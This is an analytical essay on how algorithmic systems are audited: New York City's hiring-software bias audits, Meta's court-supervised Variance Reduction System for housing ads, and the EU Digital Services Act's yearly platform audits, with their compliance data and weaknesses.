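An applicant can't use a group's ratio to find out whether the software treated them unfairly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes testing each decision separately. Barach's program replaces an applicant's protected characteristics, and details that stand in for them, with those of the most favoured group, then has the hiring software score the applicant again. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, the program flags the decision for a person to review. In his tests, reviewing the 5% of decisions the program ranked highest would have found 55% of the harmed applicants. That result is probably too favourable, because he counted applicants as harmed if the same substitution changed their outcome. He also used census and criminal justice data instead of real hiring records. The program would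 miss any stand-in for race or age that it hadn't been set up to replace.

Employers don't have to publish equivalent figures for human recruiters. As Wright and colleagues point out, an applicant who reads that the software has a ratio of 0.85 can't tell whether a person would be more or less biased.

### How many employers published an audit

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the audits to see whether job seekers could find them. The students checked the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

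These numbers don't measure the share of employers that broke the law. An employer without a report might not use hiring software, might believe the law doesn't cover its software, or might be hiding a bad result, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, who mostly take professional jobs.

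Other counts were also low. In *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Groves (2024) could identify only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. Gerchick and colleagues searched for over a year and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software. The law doesn't cover all of that software, but it seems unlikely that so few of the companies used software it does cover.

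Two studies of the audits' contents report very different rates of low ratios, largely because they counted different things. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios and found 9 of 386 below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.80. A full audit reports about 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.80, independently of the others, about 42% of full audits would include at least one, so the two findings could both be roughly right. A single low ratio in a small group may be due to chance.

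The published audits also contained obvious mistakes. An impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so it can't exceed 1.00. But 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1.00, generally because auditors had chosen a different comparison group. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date the employer began using the software, though the law requires employers to publish that date.

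### Why employers could avoid the law

The first difficulty is that each employer decides whether the law covers its software. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 said that it didn't apply to them. Some may be right, but an employer can describe a score as one factor among several, and outsiders can't see how much weight recruiters give it. An auditor could find out by comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off, as with the SCHUFA credit scores, but an employer that considers itself exempt has no reason to hire an auditor. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered software until most companies considered their tools exempt.

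An employer that accepts that the law covers it still has to get the data for the audit. Most employers lease their software from a vendor, and neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the model or its training data. The law places no duties on vendors, mainly because few are based in the city. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in late 2023 and heard that auditors had great difficulty getting data from both employers and vendors. The city's rules don't specify what access an auditor must have.

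Once the audit is done, the employer has little to gain by publishing a bad result. It doesn't have to fix the software, but the published figure could help someone sue it for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the city's law at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more, so a lawyer may consider it safer not to publish. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

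The published audits can therefore make hiring software look better than it is. Suppose 100 employers have their software audited and half get a ratio below 0.80. If 20 of the employers with ratios of 0.80 or higher publish their audits, and only one of the others does, about 95% of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.80. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that, in their experience, many, if not most, tools on the market fall short of the four-fifths guideline.

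The interviews also found some benefits. Groves reports that auditors now had a standard test and that the law had prompted some companies to adopt wider safeguards. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. An interviewee who offered services to companies preparing for audits compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before later ones can improve.

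### The Comptroller's review and changes in 2026

DCWP mostly waited for complaints. It received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article. Applicants are unlikely to complain about the software if nobody tells them it was used.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff re-examined the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). As with the German tax returns, outsiders discovered how poor the checks were only by repeating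 them. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said that DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI, which performs these bias audits, told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and it is unclear whether DCWP has fined anyone since.

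The audit requirement seems unchanged. DCWP's official page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists the 2021 law and the original rule but no amendment. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An Illinois employer can therefore break the law if its software produces discriminatory results, whereas Local Law 144 penalises only failures to audit, publish or notify.

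### Turning the law into testable criteria

The law defines a bias audit as an "impartial evaluation" that must include at least the impact ratios. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* turns these requirements into 14 criteria that an auditor can check against evidence. Eight concern the ratios. For example, the company has to define the tool and the data, and justify what it counts as a favourable outcome, since counting interviews may give a different ratio from counting job offers. It must also calculate whether differences between groups are statistically significant, which would help readers recognise a ratio based on only four people.

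The law has no requirements like the other six criteria. Three governance criteria require the company to make someone responsible for the risk of bias, define that person's duties and prove that they have been carried out. The person must also have enough influence to get the product changed. The last three criteria require a risk assessment, which can show that a ratio measures the wrong thing. For example, if the software lists candidates over several pages and recruiters mostly contact those on the first page, an auditor should compare how often each group appears there. A ratio based on everyone listed could be 1.00 even if nearly all the women were on later pages.

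Under these criteria, two auditors examining the same tool should reach more similar results. They would still rely on the company's own calculations, which they check but don't redo. None of the 14 criteria sets a minimum ratio, so a company that documented everything properly could satisfy them with a ratio of 0.50. The framework's creators also warn that competition for clients gives auditors a reason to meet only the law's minimum standards of independence.

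A legislature could add a pass mark, but applying 0.80 to every ratio would fail many tools because of chance results in small groups. A better rule would require action only when a group is large enough for the auditor to rule out chance, and would combine several years of data for smaller groups.

### Using the published figures in court

Defenders of the law can reply that an audit doesn't need a pass mark if other laws provide the consequences. Local Law 144 expressly preserves candidates' right to sue and the powers of the city's human rights commission. Without a compulsory audit, a rejected applicant would be unlikely to learn that the software selected women at 70% of the men's rate.

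This would help most at the start of a case. Under the federal law on employment discrimination, a claim based on unequal results has three steps, as Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*. The applicant first has to show that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and a ratio of 0.70 for the employer's own applicants would be good evidence of this. The employer can then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If it succeeds, the applicant has to prove that the employer could have met that need with a less discriminatory alternative. (Whether the Constitution allows rules based on unequal results is disputed.)

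The published audit is little help with the third step. An applicant might have to train a comparable model, which takes data, computing power and expertise that most people don't have. Cen and colleagues propose training as few as seven small models to estimate how fair a large one could be without losing accuracy. They have tested the method only on artificial data, and the applicant would still need the employer to provide a sample of the training data and some facts about the model's size. A law could require auditors to look for less discriminatory alternatives while they have access to the system, and to publish what they find.

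Audits under Local Law 144 don't have to report results by age, so they wouldn't help the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday*. In that case, a court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants to jointly pursue an age discrimination claim about screening software.

The reply's main weakness is that employers have more reason not to publish an audit if it would help people sue them. This might not matter if employers couldn't easily avoid publishing. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before using the software. If the law made both changes and also required vendors to hand over their customer lists, DCWP could compare those lists with the register to find employers that had no audit.

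## Meta's housing advertisements under a court-supervised outcome test

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses software to choose who sees housing advertisements. Under a settlement with the US government, it had to keep most of these ads within numerical limits on unequal delivery by sex and race from January 2023 to June 2026. An outside firm checked Meta's figures every four months. New York, by contrast, makes employers publish their hiring software's results but sets no limits on them.

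The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing, and filed the agreed settlement the same day. It was the government's first case under that act to challenge algorithmic bias, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The complaint challenged the tools that helped advertisers pick or exclude audiences by protected traits, and also the software that then chose which people in an audience saw an ad. For example, a landlord might want to reach every adult within 15 miles but have the budget to reach only some of them. If Meta's software predicts that men are more likely to click, it may show the ad mostly to men, even though the landlord never asked for that.

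According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement*, the government alleged that Meta discriminated intentionally and that its software had a disparate impact, meaning it affected protected groups differently. Meta denied liability but paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act.

Human review would not work here, because Meta's software makes a new choice each time it has a space to fill on someone's screen, and bias can't be detected from a single choice. People who aren't shown an advertisement can't appeal either, because they don't know about it.

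### Measuring the gap

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares two audiences for each housing ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of that group that Meta shows the housing ad to.

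Meta weights each eligible user by how many ads that person saw in the past 30 days. If 1,000 eligible men saw 60 ads each and 1,000 eligible women saw 40 each, men make up 60% of the baseline, and an ad that goes 60% to men has no gap. The weighting is reasonable in that Meta has more chances to reach people who use its platforms heavily, but it also builds any imbalance in Meta's earlier ad delivery into the standard. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that the goal should be independent of past delivery.

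To calculate the gap, which the settlement calls "variance", Meta takes the difference between each group's share of the baseline and its share of the ad's showings, adds up the differences without their signs, and halves the total. Take an ad for a flat with these figures:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of baseline | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Share of showings | 72% | 8% | 11% | 9% |

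The differences are 12, 7, 4 and 1 points, which add up to 24. The gap is half of that, 12%, which is the share of showings that would have to go to a different group for the two rows to match. Meta calculates a separate gap for sex.

### Estimating race

Users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta keeps no record of their race. It estimates race from surname and postcode, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 60% of Americans with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and a Black American is twice as likely as a white American to live in the user's postcode area. The odds that the user is Black are then 0.4 × 2 to 0.6, or a 57% chance. Meta uses a threshold of 50%, so it would count this user as Black. Meta also adds random noise to the totals for each group, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them.

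Some of these estimates will be wrong. The system and the compliance figures both use them, so a systematic error could make an ad look balanced when it isn't, and a reviewer who recalculated the gap from the same estimates would get the same wrong answer.

### Adjusting the bids

Ads compete for each space in an automatic auction. An ad's total value is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will act on it, plus a score for the ad's quality (Imana, Shen and colleagues, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025). Meta usually sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget.

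VRS adds a multiplier to the bid. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.1. Its total value is 0.3, so it loses to a shoe ad worth 0.35. If the housing ad has been shown to women too rarely, the system might multiply its bid by 1.3 when the viewer is probably a woman. This raises the ad's value to 0.36, and it wins. VRS measures the gap again at intervals during the campaign and uses a machine-learning model to raise or lower each bid.

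That model works from the latest gap measurement and a string of numbers that summarises the user, but doesn't receive the user's sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using those traits directly. This seems right, since the model could hardly close a racial gap unless the summary carried some information about race. The difference between direct and indirect use could still matter to a court deciding whether Meta treats users differently because of their race.

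### The targets

The settlement gave the two sides until December 2022 to agree on targets. Without an agreement, the settlement would have become void and the government could have resumed its lawsuit, so Meta had a reason to agree. After a short extension, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sent the judge the targets in a joint letter. Each target sets the share of ads whose gap must be no larger than 10% or 5%. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 showings, followed by Meta's results for May to August 2024.

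| Gap | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | By December 2023 | Result, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A second set of targets, a little lower, covered all ads with at least 300 showings, and Meta met those too.

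The final targets still let 19% of the larger ads have a racial gap of any size. They are also lenient when a group is small. If Black users make up 8% of the baseline, an ad that no Black user saw would have a gap of only 8%, which meets the 10% limit. New York's impact ratio for the same ad would be zero.

The reason for setting the target at 81.0%, rather than 75% or 95%, isn't obvious. In the second half of 2022, Meta reported to the government every month on its tests of the system and worked towards proposing the metrics itself. The targets therefore probably reflect what Meta's engineers found they could achieve, more than a judgement about how much inequality the law should tolerate.

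### What Guidehouse could check

The independent reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm. Meta proposed it and paid its fees, but the government had to consent. If the two sides had disagreed, the judge would have chosen the reviewer. Neither side could propose a firm that had worked for either of them on the case, and both had to disclose any other work the firm had done for them in the past five years. A New York employer, by comparison, can pick its auditor without anyone's consent.

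For each ad, Meta gave Guidehouse the number of showings by group, the baseline and the gap. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), its fifth report, recalculated the results for all eight targets, and every figure matched Meta's to the decimal. The match mainly shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. If Meta had miscounted the showings, Guidehouse would have repeated the mistake.

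Guidehouse did test some of the steps behind the totals. Meta estimates each baseline from a sample of about 6,000 eligible users, which gives a margin of error of roughly 1.3 percentage points for an even split between men and women. To check whether this distorted the results, Guidehouse created a set of fictional users and ads and had Meta's software sample from it. The sampling understated the share of ads within the 5% limit by about 0.6 percentage points, making Meta's results look slightly worse than they were. The privacy noise probably did too. It can move an ad across a limit in either direction, but more ads were just inside the limits than just outside, so it was likely to move more ads out than in.

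Other problems could have made Meta's results look better than they were. Some samples were too small, and the calculation left out some showings, for instance because Meta didn't know the user's postcode area. Guidehouse found that the largest possible effect of these problems was smaller than the margin by which Meta had beaten each target. Those margins ranged from 3.4 to 8 points.

But Guidehouse never had the individual records. It invented users because disaggregated data from the real period was "not available", and Meta's systems discard each eligible audience after sampling it because they lack the storage to keep it. The settlement allowed Guidehouse to ask for anything it thought necessary and let the judge decide the matter if Meta refused, but a judge can't order a company to hand over data that no longer exists. A law meant to let auditors rebuild such a test from scratch would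 have to require companies to keep the records.

### Tests from outside

Imana and colleagues checked the system without Meta's help by buying advertisements. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, one labelled as housing, which switches VRS on, and the other unlabelled. Because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, the researchers used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and two universities. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget and was shown to North Carolina voters whose race and sex appear in public records.

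Without VRS, the racial gap was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The sex gap was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS, so a small sex gap with VRS doesn't show that VRS did much to reduce it.

The racial result is weaker than it looks because Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's baseline. They estimated it by averaging the delivery of the ads that had VRS switched on, so those ads were bound to be close to it. The raw shares are more convincing. Black users received 60% to 65% of the showings of the hair-product ad without VRS, but 43% to 44% when the ad carried the housing label, close to the 42% average across all the ads. VRS clearly had a substantial effect, and these tests didn't depend on Meta's estimates of race.

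Inman's *Facebook announces new system to avoid housing ad discrimination* (2023) reported that Meta had also promised to extend VRS to employment and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as an employment or credit ad, 55% to 60% of its showings still went to Black users. Meta was running a system of the same name for these ads, but with no agreed targets and no reviewer. This is the best evidence that the court-backed targets made a difference, although it comes from a single ad repeated three times.

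### Meeting the targets without reaching more people

Imana and colleagues' main criticism is that Meta could meet every target without showing housing ads to anyone who would otherwise have missed them, because the gap is based on how many times an ad is shown rather than how many people see it. For example, an algorithm that shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a gap of zero.

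Meta could also close a gap by showing an ad less often to the favoured group. Suppose men and women each make up half the baseline, and an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women once each, for a gap of 10%. Showing it to only 400 men would remove the gap without reaching any more women. Something similar happened in the tests, where switching VRS on reduced an ad's reach by about 10% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it.

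A third weakness is that every ad counts equally, whether it has 1,000 showings or a million. Using almost 33,000 political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta used its 19% allowance on the ads with the most showings, about 79% of all showings would be exempt from the racial limit. They have no evidence that Meta did this, and Guidehouse could have checked, since it had the number of showings for each ad.

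These faults lie in the criteria, so a better auditor wouldn't have fixed them. The settlement could have counted people, set separate targets for large ads and barred Meta from reducing the total number of showings. Reaching more people also seems feasible. Imana and colleagues split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and generally reached more people in every group than VRS did. But that method sorts people openly by race and sex, which Meta designed VRS to avoid, and they don't offer it as a finished solution.

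Ebadolahi adds that VRS covers only two of the traits protected by the Fair Housing Act, omitting disability and national origin, among others, and that it ignores combinations of traits. For example, a baseline might be divided equally among white men, white women, Black men and Black women. If half of the ad's showings go to white women and half to Black men, the gaps by race and by sex are both zero, even though no Black woman has seen the ad. New York's audits, despite their faults, would reveal this because they report combinations of race and sex.

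The test also takes the eligible audience as given. If a landlord advertises only in a suburb where 95% of users are white, VRS is designed to deliver 95% of the showings to white users. The settlement partly addressed this by separately barring Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options that describe protected groups or relate closely to them.

Meta doesn't seem to have answered these criticisms publicly. When it launched VRS, Roy Austin Jr, its vice president of civil rights, said the system would "help advance the equitable distribution of ads", according to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts*. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, had already called in 2023 for audits fully independent of Meta.

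### Enforcement and the end of the term

Meta couldn't avoid its test in the ways New York employers avoid theirs. The settlement named the software, so Meta couldn't declare it exempt. Guidehouse reported to the government as well as to Meta, so Meta couldn't withhold a bad result. Meta also had to pass the test in each period, whatever its earlier results.

The sanctions were slow, however. If Guidehouse couldn't verify compliance, Meta first had to explain why and say what it would do about it. After two failed periods in a row, the government could start a formal dispute, which required at least 60 days of negotiation before a judge could impose a remedy. A shortfall could therefore last ten months or more before it reached the court. None seems to have reached it, since the docket showed no filings between January 2023 and November 2025. Guidehouse verified that Meta had met the targets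 in early 2024 and in the periods immediately before and after.

The settlement expired on 27 June 2026, ending the court order that bound Meta and the judge's power to enforce it. The parties don't appear to have renewed the settlement, and it is unclear whether Meta still applies VRS to housing ads. Public reporting of the results had stopped earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports, the latest for the period to August 2024. Guidehouse may have reported on all five later four-month periods that ended before the settlement expired, but the settlement didn't require anyone to publish the reports.

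The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, so the government could sue over discrimination that occurred after the settlement. It would have to prove its case from the beginning, because Meta admitted nothing in 2022. Other companies that deliver housing ads never had to meet the targets. A statute could impose a similar test on all companies that deliver these ads, with no end date, but legislators would have to choose the limits without a defendant in negotiations to explain what its software can do.

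## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union

Unlike the settlement over Meta's housing ads, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has no end date, and it covers all very large online platforms and search engines, including Meta's. Each must pay an independent auditor to judge once a year whether it has met its duties under the Act, which range from answering reports of illegal content to protecting children.

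Moderation, the work of deciding which posts to remove, restrict or label, involves too many decisions for people to check one by one. In the year to March 2026, TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated, about 70% of them automatically, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). If a person spent one minute checking each label, TikTok would need nearly 800 full-time employees for this task alone, and they still wouldn't see the videos that the software failed to label.

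Anyone can use a public database to follow platforms' moderation decisions almost in real time, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026). But the database contains only what the platforms send, and in December 2026 platforms and regulators were still discussing inconsistencies in it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires human involvement in individual complaints and uses auditors to check the system as a whole. Under Article 20(6), a platform can't decide a user's complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. If 1% of TikTok's AI labels led to a complaint and each complaint took five minutes, about 40 employees could handle them. Supervising a decision may involve less work than making it, so software can still do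 much of the work on complaints.

### What Article 37 requires

The audit duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A service's first audit period starts four months after it receives notice of its designation, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start. The first audit of ChatGPT should therefore be complete by about December 2027.

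Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces in full, lets the platform choose its auditor but restricts the choice. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer its questions and not try to influence it. Auditors of hiring software in New York have no comparable right of access.

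The auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to say what it will do, and can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative steps it has taken. It must publish the audit report within three months of the audit, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The EU's AI Act will not impose comparable requirements on hiring software, which its developer mostly assesses alone.

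The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), adopted in October 2023, sets the detailed rules. It requires "reasonable" assurance, the higher of the accountants' two levels, on every duty. To reach it, the auditor estimates how likely the platform is to break a rule, how likely the platform's controls are to miss the breach, and how likely the auditor is to miss it too. Financial auditors traditionally multiply the three to get the overall risk of overlooking a breach. If the first chance is 50% and the second 40%, an auditor who accepts an overall risk of 5% can miss a quarter of the breaches that get past the controls, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the controls catch nothing, the auditor can miss only a tenth. The rules don't fix the acceptable risk, so two auditors can both claim reasonable assurance after doing quite different amounts of work.

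The rules also call for auditors to test algorithms, for example by remeasuring the accuracy figures a platform reports. Suppose a platform reports that 2% of its automated removals are mistaken. An auditor has experts re-examine 3,000 randomly chosen removals, and they find 150 mistakes. The true rate is about 5%, give or take 0.8 percentage points, so the platform's figure is too low. The Act requires accuracy figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Repeating the test in all of them would take 6,000 hours at five minutes a removal, or about a year's work for four people, which a large platform can easily afford. But the Act doesn't set a maximum error rate, so a platform that accurately reported a rate of 30% would pass this test.

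### The results since 2024

The first 19 services published their audit reports in November and December 2024. Auditors had tested the services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits. Every service except Wikipedia received a negative report, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*.

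The second round, in late 2025, covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted 19 negative opinions, one positive with comments (Snapchat) and one fully positive (Stripchat, a pornography site). Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Two more services, Temu and XNXX, had not published a report by December 2025. Platforms began publishing third-round reports in November 2026, but some have not yet done so.

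The overall opinions are almost useless for comparing platforms, because failing a single duty generally makes the opinion negative. On individual duties, auditors reached a negative conclusion only 6% of the time in 2025, down from 11% a year earlier. Some of the improvement is probably real. For instance, the share of services that failed the duty to process reports of illegal content properly fell from 36% to 14%.

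But the headline percentages seem to leave out the duties that auditors declined to judge. Suppose an auditor fails a platform on 10 duties out of 100, and the next year's auditor declines to judge those 10. The failure rate would drop from 10% to zero, even if the platform had changed nothing.

KPMG's breakdown by duty does include these cases and is more informative. The table shows the conclusions for five duties in the 2025 round, rounded to whole percentages.

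| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have qualified staff supervise complaint decisions | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, and how to contest it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

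Auditors failed platforms most often on the second duty, which has a concrete test of whether the platform promptly sent a notice with the required information. They mostly added comments on the two broad duties about risk. The good result on complaints shows that platforms had qualified staff supervising the decisions, as Article 20(6) requires, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they corrected.

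### X's two auditors

X, formerly Twitter, received one of the harshest reports of the first round and a very different one a year later. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or to people's rights. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, assessed its compliance with its duties on these risks despite the investigation, and was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on those duties.

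According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation software, moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of the data risks but never produced it. FTI also objected that X listed its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" only as a way to reduce risk. Under this policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI expected X to consider whether the policy could also increase risk, because posts that stay online can still do harm.

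X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the law was unclear and that the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI. X then hired another accounting firm, BDO, whose report covers August 2024 to June 2025. BDO reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Its conclusions on other duties were all positive or positive with comments, but its overall opinion was negative because so many investigations were open.

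BDO was following the advice of the European Contact Group, an industry coalition to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. In many cases, the group advises auditors not to judge whether a platform has met a duty that the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence the auditors haven't seen. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to judge systemic risk for this reason.

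That reason seems weak. Reasonable assurance doesn't require an auditor to have seen everything, and FTI could reach conclusions from what X did and didn't give it. Albert suspects the firms also worry about their liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Article 37 lets an auditor explain why it couldn't form an opinion. But if every investigation counts as a sufficient explanation, auditors will give no opinion on the duties that worry regulators most, possibly for years while appeals continue.

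Nobody outside X can be sure why it changed auditors. The Act lets platforms change auditors, and doing so can protect independence by keeping an auditor from getting too close to its client. But X could replace a critical auditor without anyone's consent, and the ban on fees that depend on the audit's result does little if the auditor's next contract can depend on that result. Meta's housing settlement handled this better by requiring the government's consent to the reviewer. The EU could require the Commission's approval before a platform replaces an auditor that has given it a negative opinion.

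### Platforms that write their own criteria

The Act's criteria are not definite enough for an auditor, a deeper problem that replacing the auditors would not solve. The Act requires platforms to assess systemic risks and take reasonable measures against them, but it doesn't specify how much disinformation is too much, or how far a video service must reduce the harm to teenagers' mental health.

Under the Commission's rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor should base the audit criteria on them. If the platform meets its benchmarks but the auditor has reservations about them, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments". A platform that sets itself an easy benchmark can therefore expect some criticism, but will not necessarily fail the audit. The auditor chooses its own methods and can suggest a better benchmark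 in its comments.

Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedure on these duties, such as whether the platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, a platform must assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. None said that a particular feature should have been assessed, which would have required deciding what counts as critical.

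Leaving the duties broad has some justification. The same Act covers an encyclopedia, a clothes shop and a video app, and a detailed rule written for one would fit the others badly. Many people would also object if the Commission, let alone an accounting firm, set a numerical limit on lawful but misleading posts. But before the Commission proposed the Act, Heine (2020) warned in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the ‘Black Box’* that vague rules could set "unachievable standards" and impose "undue burdens". In practice, they seem to have made a good audit result easier to get.

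Regulators have since filled some of the gaps. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their procedures with them, according to Scott and Jahangir. That same month, a code of conduct on disinformation became a benchmark for the duty to reduce risks, and its signatories must have their compliance audited every year, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*. Auditors may also use reports by the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators.

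### The charge of audit-washing

An audit without clear standards can make a bad system look respectable. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing". One of its examples comes from the United States, where companies that settle privacy cases often have to hire an outside assessor. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it lost several court rulings, some of which suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals instead of an outside standard, and the DSA's audit criteria are worryingly similar.

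Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, warn that audit firms working under contract, including the four largest accounting firms, may cater to their clients' interests, and they want researchers and civil society to examine platforms too. A platform also can't hire a firm as its auditor for at least a year after paying it for advice on complying with the Act. Because there are so few large audit firms, limits like this can leave a platform short of candidates.

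Accounting firms also bring their own idea of what an audit is for. Michael Power, who described the "regress of mistrust", called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort (cited in Mökander, 2023, *Auditing of AI*). This helps explain why the DSA auditors recommended so many policies and training courses.

In the first round, the big audit firms gave nearly all of their clients a negative opinion, which doesn't fit the strict version of the charge against paid auditors, that they simply tell clients what they want to hear. They also found errors that no outsider could have detected, such as published figures that didn't match the company's internal data. At some platforms, weak controls had caused duplicate entries in the Commission's database of moderation decisions and kept other entries from reaching it. Zornetta (2026) considers the audits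 one of the Act's most significant innovations because nobody could previously verify what platforms disclosed about themselves. The charge against auditors is more convincing for systemic risk, where they have mostly reviewed paperwork.

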